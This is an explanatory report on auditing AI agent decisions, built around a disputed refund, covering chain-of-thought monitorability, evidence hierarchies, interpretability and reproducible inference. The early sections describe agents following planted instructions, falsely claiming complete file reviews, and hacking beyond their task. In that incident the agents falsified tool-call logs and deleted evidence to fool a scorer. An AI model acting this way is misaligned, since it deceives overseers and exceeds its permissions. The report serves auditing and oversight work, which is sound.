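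Reasoning text can also include sentences that had no effect on the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who show that a model may keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. An engineer reading ten careful sentences about the returns policy could not tell which of them, if any, affected the decision.

### When reasoning text is informative

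The best argument for reading a model's reasoning is that the model sometimes has to write it down to complete a task. Each token comes from one pass through the network's layers, which allows only a limited number of successive operations. A conventional model that needs more has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so part of the computation is in text that a reader can follow. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task.

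By this argument, reasoning text should be far more useful for an agent that reconciles a long set of accounts than for one that compares 47 days with a limit of 30. A current model can make that comparison, or follow a planted instruction, without writing anything. The engineer should therefore expect the reasoning to be of little help in explaining the refund.

In 2025 Korbak and colleagues published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls it "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break the opportunity into five conditions:

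1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
4. A monitor reading the text catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the text than with the actions alone.

Several of these conditions have weakened. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors and could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. Training can also make models harder to monitor. If developers penalise a model for certain content in its reasoning, it may learn to omit that content while continuing the behaviour.

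Gema and colleagues examined the fifth condition by having two other models look for answers that followed a planted preference, with and without access to the reasoning. Access to the reasoning detectably helped the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference had been planted in the user's message. It helped the older GPT-4o-mini with both ways of planting the preference.

An operator may not have the agent's original reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 670 contained any text marked as thinking. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests that the tools had saved summaries.

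The contents of saved reasoning can still be valuable, even if its omissions prove little. If the text at step 3 had read "the template tells me to disregard the rules, so I will refund in full", the engineer would have known which input to test first.

### Final reports compared with logs

Early work on false reports often gave the model a motive to deceive. In a simulated insider-trading study by Scheurer and colleagues, for instance, the model had wrongdoing to hide. Such studies show that a model can give a false account, but they don't measure how often agents do so in ordinary work.

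Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured it without any such pressure. They asked agents to review a set of files, for example to find security faults in a billing service or to check mathematical proofs before sign-off, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context. The researchers compared each report with the recorded tool calls. They counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it had entered the context, even if the agent had read very little of the file.

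Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, completed 1,140 runs. In 774 of them, or 67.9 percent, the agent did not touch every file. Its report on those incomplete reviews fell into one of three groups:

- **False claim of a complete review:** 409 runs, 52.8 percent
- **No mention of the gap:** 213 runs, 27.5 percent
- **Admission that the review was incomplete:** 152 runs, 19.6 percent

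Together, the first two groups bring the misleading share to 80.4 percent. The false claims also hid real failures, since agents that made them missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. An AI judge sorted the reports, so the exact shares depend partly on how it classified them, but the finding that files went unread comes directly from the tool calls.

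Newer models were not consistently more truthful about their work. Fable 5 touched every file in 47 of its 100 runs, the most of any model, but falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. Grok-4.6 made only 8 explicit false claims, so it would seem honest to a reader who checked only for false statements, but in 54 runs it did not mention that it had skipped files.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied what agents leave out of their final reports on real work. Across sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. This ratio is not a fault in itself, because a summary should leave out most routine actions. But when the researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action in the run, it recovered about a fifth of the log. The figures were no different for sessions that a human later had to correct, so a report's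 lack of detail did not indicate that a session had gone wrong.

They also compared each report with the plan the agent had stated beforehand. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan. An auditor should therefore not treat agreement between an agent's plan and its report as independent confirmation of what the agent did, since the same model wrote both.

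An independent record can show what happened even when the agent has changed the evidence. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which a planted file took the place of a software library, so that an agent could run the planted code by accident. Some agents noticed the problem but falsely stated in their final reports that the code had not run. In one trial, GPT-5.6-luna deleted the marker file the code had left, and in another it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. File system logs that the researchers kept separately still contained the earlier events.

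### Ranking evidence by who controls it

Auditors already have a rule for conflicts like these. They trust a bank's statement of a company's balance more than the company's own statement. Ren and colleagues apply the same rule to agents and list five levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence
2. Internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory
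3. Repeating the work or testing it under stress
4. Inspection of the model
5. Confirmation from outside, such as a broker's records

Ren and colleagues assign evidence a level based on where it came from, what supports it, and who could have changed it. In their invented trading case, the agent's books show 3,000 Nvidia shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Reading the agent's reasoning would not reveal the discrepancy. They conclude that nobody should sign off a stage of an agent's work without evidence from at least one source the agent does not control.

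In the refund case, the agent's confirmation message ranks lowest on this list, and the shop's trace is one level above it. The payment company's statement ranks highest as evidence of whether $240 left the account, but it doesn't show why, so the auditor still needs the trace.

### Actions and motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning text and on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Some of its findings are based on logged actions and others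 on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

| Finding | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files | The contents of the board | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Logged messages and actions | AI agents did much of the sorting |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | Recorded commands and outputs, with the agents' comments on them | Subtler falsification could have escaped notice |
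| 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour wanted information about how the test was scored | Reasoning text | An AI agent assigned the motives, and METR had no time to inspect them carefully |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Reasoning text | The scans covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |

The counts are the stronger findings because the investigators could check them against a second record. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. They had no comparable check for motives. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so they could not give it an altered context and see whether it still joined the attack.

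However, a log of actions alone would have made little sense. Within hours the agents had found a way to generate the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they kept working for days instead of submitting them. Their reasoning and messages show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check in place.

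The incident also shows that recorded actions can be false. Agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts looked for ways to change them, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain some altered tool calls. The cases the investigators found were small tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned another, and the agent's reasoning exposed the error in the log by noting that the trick had worked. A tool's output may not be independent evidence if the agent can alter the machine that produces it.

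The agents' reasoning contained very few signs that they wanted to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. Finding few signs is weaker evidence than finding an explicit plan to hide would have been, because reasoning text can omit what matters. The investigators also delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive.

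### What a complete record does not explain

Structural traceability lets the engineer check the path to a decision, but it doesn't make the model's computation intelligible. With a complete record, the weights and the original software and hardware, the engineer can re-execute step 3 and obtain every activation. But the activations are a very long list of numbers, which doesn't show in terms a person could use whether the model treated the planted text as a command, misread the delivery date or gave weight to the customer's complaint.

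Experiments that change one step and replay the rest, covered in a later section, can show which inputs mattered. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computation itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how early researchers looked for single neurons that respond to a recognisable concept, such as an object in a picture. A network may spread a concept over many neurons, so later work turned to circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out a computation. Some recent circuits use learned features, patterns of activation that stand for something more specific than a neuron does. Other researchers study the geometry of activity across many units.

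To investigate the refund, an interpretability researcher could recompute the activations at step 3 and look for a feature that is active on text the model treats as an instruction. If that feature were strongly active on the template, and weakening it made the refund less likely, the engineer would have evidence about the model's computation that did not depend on anything the model wrote.

Two analysts might find different explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate circuit of logic gates, and found that incompatible explanations can all satisfy the field's criteria. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a single circuit can score well on faithfulness even if it combines separate mechanisms that the model uses for different examples.

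Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters to an auditor. He searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the circuit responsible for a standard task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. He repeated the search under thousands of combinations of settings, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result, all taken from published software. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends on a few components in the model's late layers.

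Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Mahale calculated how often two of them disagree as

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of combinations that produced a statement and n_c is the number that produced statement c. The result was 73.2 percent. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, came from 41.1 percent of the combinations. The next, at 28.5 percent, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. The median pair of circuits had only 4 percent of their connections in common.

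Some of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which depends on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, pairs still disagreed 27.1 percent of the time about where in the model the behaviour lies. When everyone had to use the same scoring metric, the most influential setting, the full statements still disagreed 59.4 percent of the time. The circuits were not arbitrary, however, since at equal size their statements disagreed 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 42.3 percent for random sets of connections.

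Mahale studied one small model on one task and makes no claim about larger models. More than half the combinations yielded no acceptable circuit, and about half of the remaining ones used the same scoring metric. The study also concerns a general behaviour, whereas the engineer has to explain a single refund. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that inspecting a model should always rank above ordinary logs, as it does in Ren and colleagues' ranking. An auditor who receives a circuit as evidence should ask which settings produced it and whether other reasonable settings lead to the same statement.

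### Explanations built from records

The customer and the shop's manager will not read a trace, so someone has to write an explanation. Ren and colleagues accept a readable account as long as every statement in it cites the records it is based on. A language model can draft this account, since a reader can check the citations no matter who wrote it.

Linking an account to records seems to help readers. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 14 researchers review two long agent runs, one in an ordinary chat workspace and one in a workspace that linked the agent's goals, decisions and outputs. Both workspaces gave access to the full transcript. Participants reported that the linked version made decisions clearer and took less effort, but such impressions can be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface for finding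 agents' errors improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

An explanation of the refund could consist of the following statements.

| Statement | Entry cited | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had the ticket and its pasted template when it decided. | Step 3, outputs used; step 1 | Supported |
| The order record gave a delivery date 47 days earlier, outside the 30-day window. | Step 2 | Supported |
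| The agent requested $240 and the shop paid that amount. | Steps 3 and 4, payment reference 8814-4 | Supported, if the payment company's statement agrees |
| No employee approved the refund. | Step 3, authority; no approval elsewhere in the run | Supported, if the harness records every approval |
| The planted instruction caused the refund. | None | Unresolved |

The fourth statement is harder to check than the first three because it concerns something that did not happen. Citing one entry cannot prove it, so the checker has to search the whole run and know that the harness would have recorded any approval. The last statement needs an experiment, and until someone runs one, the explanation should claim no more than the first row does. Pang and colleagues use the same label, "unresolved", for such cases.

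Checking the citations catches false statements but not selective ones. An explanation that left out the first row would pass, even though it concealed the template. The checker should therefore also work backwards from the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission as

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the account mentions) / (all logged actions).

For a single decision, a high score is acceptable if the missing actions are irrelevant. A more useful test is to list every input to step 3 and ask whether omitting each one would change a reader's conclusion. Another is to give the explanation to someone who has not seen the record, ask them what the agent received and did, and compare their answer with the trace.

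An operator with thousands of explanations to check will want to use a model, but the model needs testing first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to decide whether the log supported an agent's claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions about how often the agents' claims were false. The shop could run a similar test by planting errors in correct explanations, such as changing $240 to $204 or citing the wrong version of the instructions, and counting how many the model finds.

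## Getting the model to give the same output twice

To re-execute step 3 of the refund run, the engineer sends the recorded context through the model again and compares the new output with the recorded one. They may differ because the sampler drew different random numbers, or because the server did the same arithmetic in a different order and got slightly different probabilities. Recording the random draws, or the key that generates them, and reusing them prevents differences from sampling. The numerical variation remains even at temperature zero, when the sampler draws no random numbers.

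### Reproducing the random draws

A sampler's random numbers come from a formula, so a generator that starts from the same seed produces the same numbers. On a busy server, this works only if every request has its own generator. If requests share one, the numbers the refund request gets depend on how many other requests took numbers before it.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, avoids this. It adds random noise to the model's scores and takes the token with the highest total. In the standard form of this method, the total for token i is

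zᵢ / T + gᵢ,

where zᵢ is the model's raw score for the token (its logit), T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise from a Gumbel distribution. This picks each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. SGLang computes the noise from the request's seed with a hash function, so other requests cannot affect it.

An operator could meet Mahale's requirement for keyed randomness by deriving each model call's seed from that call's key. The operator has to send the seed explicitly, because SGLang otherwise uses the seed 42 for every request, according to its documentation page *Deterministic Inference*. An engineer who kept the default and sent the refund context a hundred times would get the same answer each time, and could mistake a 30 percent chance of a refund for a certainty.

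### Why the same calculation gives different results

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Horace He illustrates the rounding in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) with decimal numbers kept to three significant digits, where 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right therefore gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the same numbers in pairs, as (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4), gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

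The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Servers run requests through the model in batches to make better use of the GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, some of the GPU's cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum between two cores and adds the numbers in pairs. In a batch of four, every core is busy, and one core adds all four numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1,010 alone and 1,000 in the batch.

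Batch size depends in turn on traffic. The refund request shared the GPU with the other requests active at 14:03 that day. No text passes from one request to another, but the number of requests in the batch affects the rounding. Someone who sent the server the same requests in the same batches would get the same outputs. However, the trace of a single run does not contain the other requests, so nobody can recreate the batch from it.

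He found that concurrent threads, which engineers have often blamed, are mostly not the reason a language model's output varies. Threads can change a result when a GPU's cores add to a total in the order they finish, which is unpredictable. This operation, called an atomic add, is usually absent from the calculations that produce a model's output, because software can combine partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. Some code does use atomic adds. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for vLLM, another open-source serving program, lists them among the things vLLM's deterministic mode replaces, in the code for small fine-tuning add-ons called LoRA adapters.

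Sending one request at a time usually helps because the differences come from batch size; it would not help if they came from threads. Consistent with this, Shah found that a local model serving single requests repeated its output exactly.

### How a rounding difference changes the output

He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The server produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

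Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the output only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, with the same question and preceding text, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. With random sampling, a rounding difference can change the output even without a near tie. If the refund token covers the interval from 0 to 0.30 and the recorded draw is 0.2999, a drop in the token's probability to 0.2998 changes the decision.

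Once one token differs between two runs, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through the small model Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under load. The outputs commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly any tokens matched after the first difference. A short tool call should therefore be easier to reproduce than one that follows thousands of tokens of reasoning.

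Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They also compared three number formats: FP32, which uses 32 bits, and FP16 and BF16, which use 16. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

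| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

One problem is worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points is almost three problems. The reasoning models varied more because they write much longer answers and their two most likely tokens often have close probabilities. On a larger set, MATH500, the 7B reasoning model gave differing outputs for more than 90 percent of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

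Full FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of outputs that differed below 3.4 percent. Higher precision makes changed tokens rarer, but the order of additions still varies with the batch.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant server adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Most of a model's operations treat each number separately and need no change. Horace He identified three operations that add up many numbers, and rewrote the kernel for each (the GPU program that carries it out).

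- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the sum of their squares. The fix is to keep each token's sum on one core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
- **Matrix multiplication** produces outputs that are each a sum of many products. For small batches, fast software splits these sums between cores or switches to a hardware instruction with a different internal order. The fix is to use one configuration for every batch size, which made He's version about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's own library.
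- **Attention** combines information from all earlier tokens, so the order of its sums can also depend on how many of those tokens the server has already cached. The fix is to put new tokens' keys and values into the cache first, then cut the sequence into pieces of fixed size. A sequence of 1,000 tokens becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of a number of equal pieces that depends on how busy the GPU is.

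With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. He measured the slowdown on a smaller model, which took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with the default software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42.

### What serving software supports, and at what cost

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a deterministic mode that one setting turns on, and both accept a seed for sampling above temperature zero. vLLM's mode is still in beta and runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, several AMD Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs. Its developers have tested it on models ranging from small versions of Llama and Qwen to DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's mode supports three attention implementations, but one of them, FlashInfer, cannot be used with SGLang's cache of earlier prompts in this mode.

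The measured costs vary widely.

| Source | Test | Cost of the deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Early version for vLLM, 8-billion-parameter model | 26 seconds became 42 to 55 |
| LMSYS | SGLang, 8-billion-parameter model, two attention implementations | 34.35 percent slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests | 931 tokens a second became about 415 |
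| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0, large models | Up to 74 percent less throughput; one generation step went from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds |

In the test by Gond and colleagues, one request that needed a deterministic output also slowed down the ten that didn't. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens normally and then recalculates them in fixed-size windows. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last match. More than half of requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check, which would suit a shop that wants repeatable outputs for refund decisions but not for small talk.

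Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every generation batch to a constant size with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With a single active request, however, it was slower than that mode once the fixed size exceeded 64, so it suits large offline jobs better than a help desk with few requests.

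Factors other than batch size also change the order of additions. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition. With the weights, number formats, software and hardware fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must produce bitwise identical logits and the same tokens at every output position that both reach.

They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 against this standard, each with two attention implementations. They varied the batch, how much of the prompt the server read at a time, and whether it reused cached work. They also compared the logits from generating a text with those from reading the same text as input. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four set-ups matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with Triton attention, matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating and reading. On Gemma3-4B,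 which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, all four set-ups had mismatches in every category. A logit mismatch does not always change a token, but these results show that turning on deterministic mode does not guarantee matching logits for an untested model.

These extra conditions matter especially for agents. At step 3, the server may have cached the first part of the context from step 1, but a re-execution weeks later processes the whole context from the beginning. An engineer who wants the probability of each recorded token also feeds the output in as text instead of generating it. Qin and colleagues built their own server to satisfy the full definition, with machine-checked proofs, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. So far it runs on a single GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

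An operator has to turn on deterministic mode before the agent makes the decision that someone later disputes. The shop's record lists its server as "not batch-invariant", so the rounding at step 3 depended on a batch that nobody recorded. Rerunning the step in deterministic mode would give the same output each time, but not necessarily the original one.

### What hosted providers offer

Companies that rent a model have less control, in some respects less than they had in 2023. That November, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", an identifier for the weights and server configuration behind a response. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) told developers to expect mostly identical outputs if both matched. In its demonstration, five requests at temperature zero with the same seed and fingerprint produced four different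 texts. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both match.

OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, but according to a developer's post on the company's forum, *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*, that interface does not accept a seed.

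Developers often cannot set the temperature either, so they cannot request greedy decoding, let alone exact repetition. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and the two other main sampling settings. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a gateway for calling models from many providers, the previous version, Fable 5.1, returned an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, according to a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, although GPT-5.2 accepts them when its reasoning is off.

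OpenAI's older interface can still return the probabilities of up to 20 candidates for each token, though support differs between models. Where this works, a renter can at least see whether the first token of the refund call was nearly tied with another candidate. Otherwise the renter can only send the recorded context many times and count how often each action comes back. A later section covers the separate problem of proving which model produced the original output.

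### What still breaks re-execution

A recorded key and batch-invariant kernels are not enough to reproduce an output on a different type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) ran LayerCast's matrix multiplications on identical numbers using three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. In each of the seven test cases, at least two of the GPUs gave results that were not bit-for-bit identical. NVIDIA's library chooses different kernels for different GPUs, and the circuits that speed up matrix multiplication round in undocumented ways that change between GPU generations.

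Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that avoid those circuits and fix the order of additions. The kernels gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs in all seven cases. They cover only the model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, and not attention or normalisation. For now, an operator who may need to re-execute a decision should keep access to the same type of GPU.

Software changes can have the same effect. Qin and colleagues exclude other compiler versions, kernels and number formats from their guarantee. Even restarting unchanged software can matter, because some programs time several kernel configurations at start-up and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on one GPU, it picked a different configuration for one of nine matrix shapes. The operator should therefore save the chosen configurations and a complete copy of the server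 software.

Large models run on several GPUs that each compute part of a sum, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order of additions, which can change the rounding. vLLM's deterministic mode fixes the order in which it combines the parts, except for some unusual matrix sizes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that give the same bits even when the number of GPUs changes. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and Qin and colleagues note that some designs limit how many tokens a sub-network accepts. A token's path can then depend on other requests' tokens, which is a larger effect than rounding.

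Some apparent numerical variation comes from an unnoticed change in the input. The template that turns messages into a prompt for Llama 3.2 normally inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, up to 37.60 percent of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs because the date had changed. Saving the final token sequence, instead of just the messages, prevents this mistake.

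Finally, the model may no longer be available. AWS's page *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a launch date of 16 April 2026 and allows for the model's withdrawal from 16 April 2027. A dispute over a decision can easily last longer than a year. After withdrawal, the operator can still reconstruct the decision and play back the harness, but nobody outside the provider can re-execute the model call. An operator of an open-weight model can keep the weights for as long as necessary.

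### Measuring the baseline

Before interpreting a mismatch, the engineer needs to know how often re-executions differ when nobody has changed anything. The following procedure measures that baseline rate for single model calls. The next section covers the additional rules for comparing whole runs.

1. Take the disputed context and a sample of ordinary ones from the same period, each as a final sequence of tokens.
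2. Keep the weights, software, hardware, sampling settings and random key the same throughout. If a provider accepts no seed, the baseline will include sampling variation as well as rounding.
3. Decide what counts as a difference: any bit of the logits, any word of the text, or the action (the tool and its arguments).
4. Send each context many times under realistic conditions: alone and in batches of several sizes, with an empty and a full cache, and at different times of day.
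5. For each mismatch, note the position of the first differing token, which Yuan and colleagues call the divergence index, and the probabilities of the top two tokens there.
6. Calculate the rate separately for each context and each kind of difference, and report the number of trials.

The formula Mahale used for disagreeing statements about a circuit also gives the chance that two re-executions of a context differ, where N is the number of re-executions and n_c is the number that gave result c. In He's experiment, that chance depends heavily on the choice in step 3. The most common text appeared 78 times in 1,000, so two answers differed somewhere at least 92 percent of the time. When only the start of Feynman's birthplace is compared, "Queens" or "New York City", two answers differed 1.6 percent of the time.

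Small tests miss rare differences. If 8 in 1,000 answers are unusual, a test of 20 repetitions has an 85 percent chance of finding none of them. As a rule of thumb, if n independent repetitions all agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3/n at 95 percent confidence. SGLang's test suite runs 50 trials by default. Its deterministic mode gave the same output in all 50, while the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs. That result alone is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 6 percent in deterministic mode.

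A short test is more sensitive if it compares probabilities as well as text. Zhao and colleagues generated at most eight tokens per prompt, fewer than the 102 that the Feynman answers shared before they diverged. But they also required each token's probability to match exactly, so their test would detect many rounding differences before they changed a word.

Suppose the shop's engineer re-executes step 3 under ordinary load 300 times with the recorded key, and the model requests the refund in 288 of the runs. About 4 percent of runs then end in a refusal, so a single refusal is no reason to doubt the record. If the model instead refuses in 295 of the 300 runs, rounding could still explain the original refund, but only as a rare event, so the engineer should first check whether the record is missing an input or the server has changed.

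## Replaying a recorded run and judging whether it matches

An engineer can re-execute a single model call from its context. Replaying a whole run also requires starting the harness in the right state, giving each call the right recorded reply, and deciding which differences count. Two replays that pass every check can still diverge at the next step.

### Record and replay in ordinary software

Record-and-replay debuggers save a program's inputs, then run the program again to recompute everything else. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes one such debugger, rr. Processors are mostly deterministic, so a program that starts from the same memory and receives the same inputs takes the same path. The recorder also saves anything unpredictable that happens inside the program.

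rr records at the boundary between the program and the operating system's kernel. When the program asks the kernel to read a file, rr saves the bytes that come back. During replay, rr stops the program at the same request, writes the saved bytes into memory and lets the program continue, without opening the file. Because the kernel can interrupt a program at any moment, rr also records the timing of each interruption, measured by how many conditional branches the processor had completed. It runs only one thread at a time and records every switch between threads. Together, these measures slowed programs by less than a factor of two on the workloads rr's developers cared about most.

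The method fails if something crosses the boundary unrecorded. For example, another process may change memory it shares with the program without making any request to the kernel. rr switches off the common kinds of sharing, and users can often handle the rest by recording the other process as well.

For an agent, the boundary usually goes around the harness. The recorder saves what the model and the tools return, and the harness recomputes the rest. Developers who use Chawla and Koul's Chronicle mark each call whose result could change between runs. If they forget to mark one, that call runs live during the replay and no check detects the mistake.

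### Restoring the state and supplying the responses

To play back the refund run, the engineer's software would go through these steps:

1. Restore the state in which the harness started, including its code, configuration, memory and files, the recorded time, and the position of any random-number generator.
2. Start the harness and intercept every model call and tool call.
3. Find the record for each call, check that the request is the same, and return the recorded result.
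4. At the first request that does not match, stop, or branch into a new run with a record of its own.
5. Keep any call that goes out live away from real money, data and people.

A replay needs saved copies of files because rerunning the original commands could produce different ones. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that saves a version of the agent's working folder before and after every call and restores files from those versions. But an agent's state may extend beyond its working folder. *Returning to Development States* (2026) reports an experiment in which a new agent took over a partly finished coding task that depended on a database outside the code repository. The agent failed all five attempts when only the code changes were restored, but succeeded in four out of five when the whole machine was restored. In the remaining attempt, the database was present, but the agent declared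 the task finished without making a change the database still needed.

### Matching each call to its record

Replay software can match calls by position, by content or by both. Chronicle matches by position. It reports an error if the harness makes more or fewer calls than in the recorded run, but Chawla and Koul acknowledge that it misses a change in order if the counts stay the same. It also misses a changed refund amount.

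Nakajima's system, ActiveGraph, matches by content. It stores each model reply under a hash of the full request and each tool result under the tool's name and arguments, so a request for a different amount would match no record. But content alone can be ambiguous. If an agent looks up an order before and after refunding it, the two requests are identical and the correct replies differ. Luan and colleagues require both position and content to match, which is the safest rule for an agent that makes one call at a time. When several agents work in parallel, their calls may arrive in a different order for harmless reasons, and a strict position check can then end the replay early.

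Content matching also has to ignore meaningless differences, such as the order of fields in a tool's input. Khatchadourian advises choosing deliberately which differences to ignore, and not dropping fields from the comparison just to raise the agreement score. A difference in account numbers, for instance, should always count as a mismatch.

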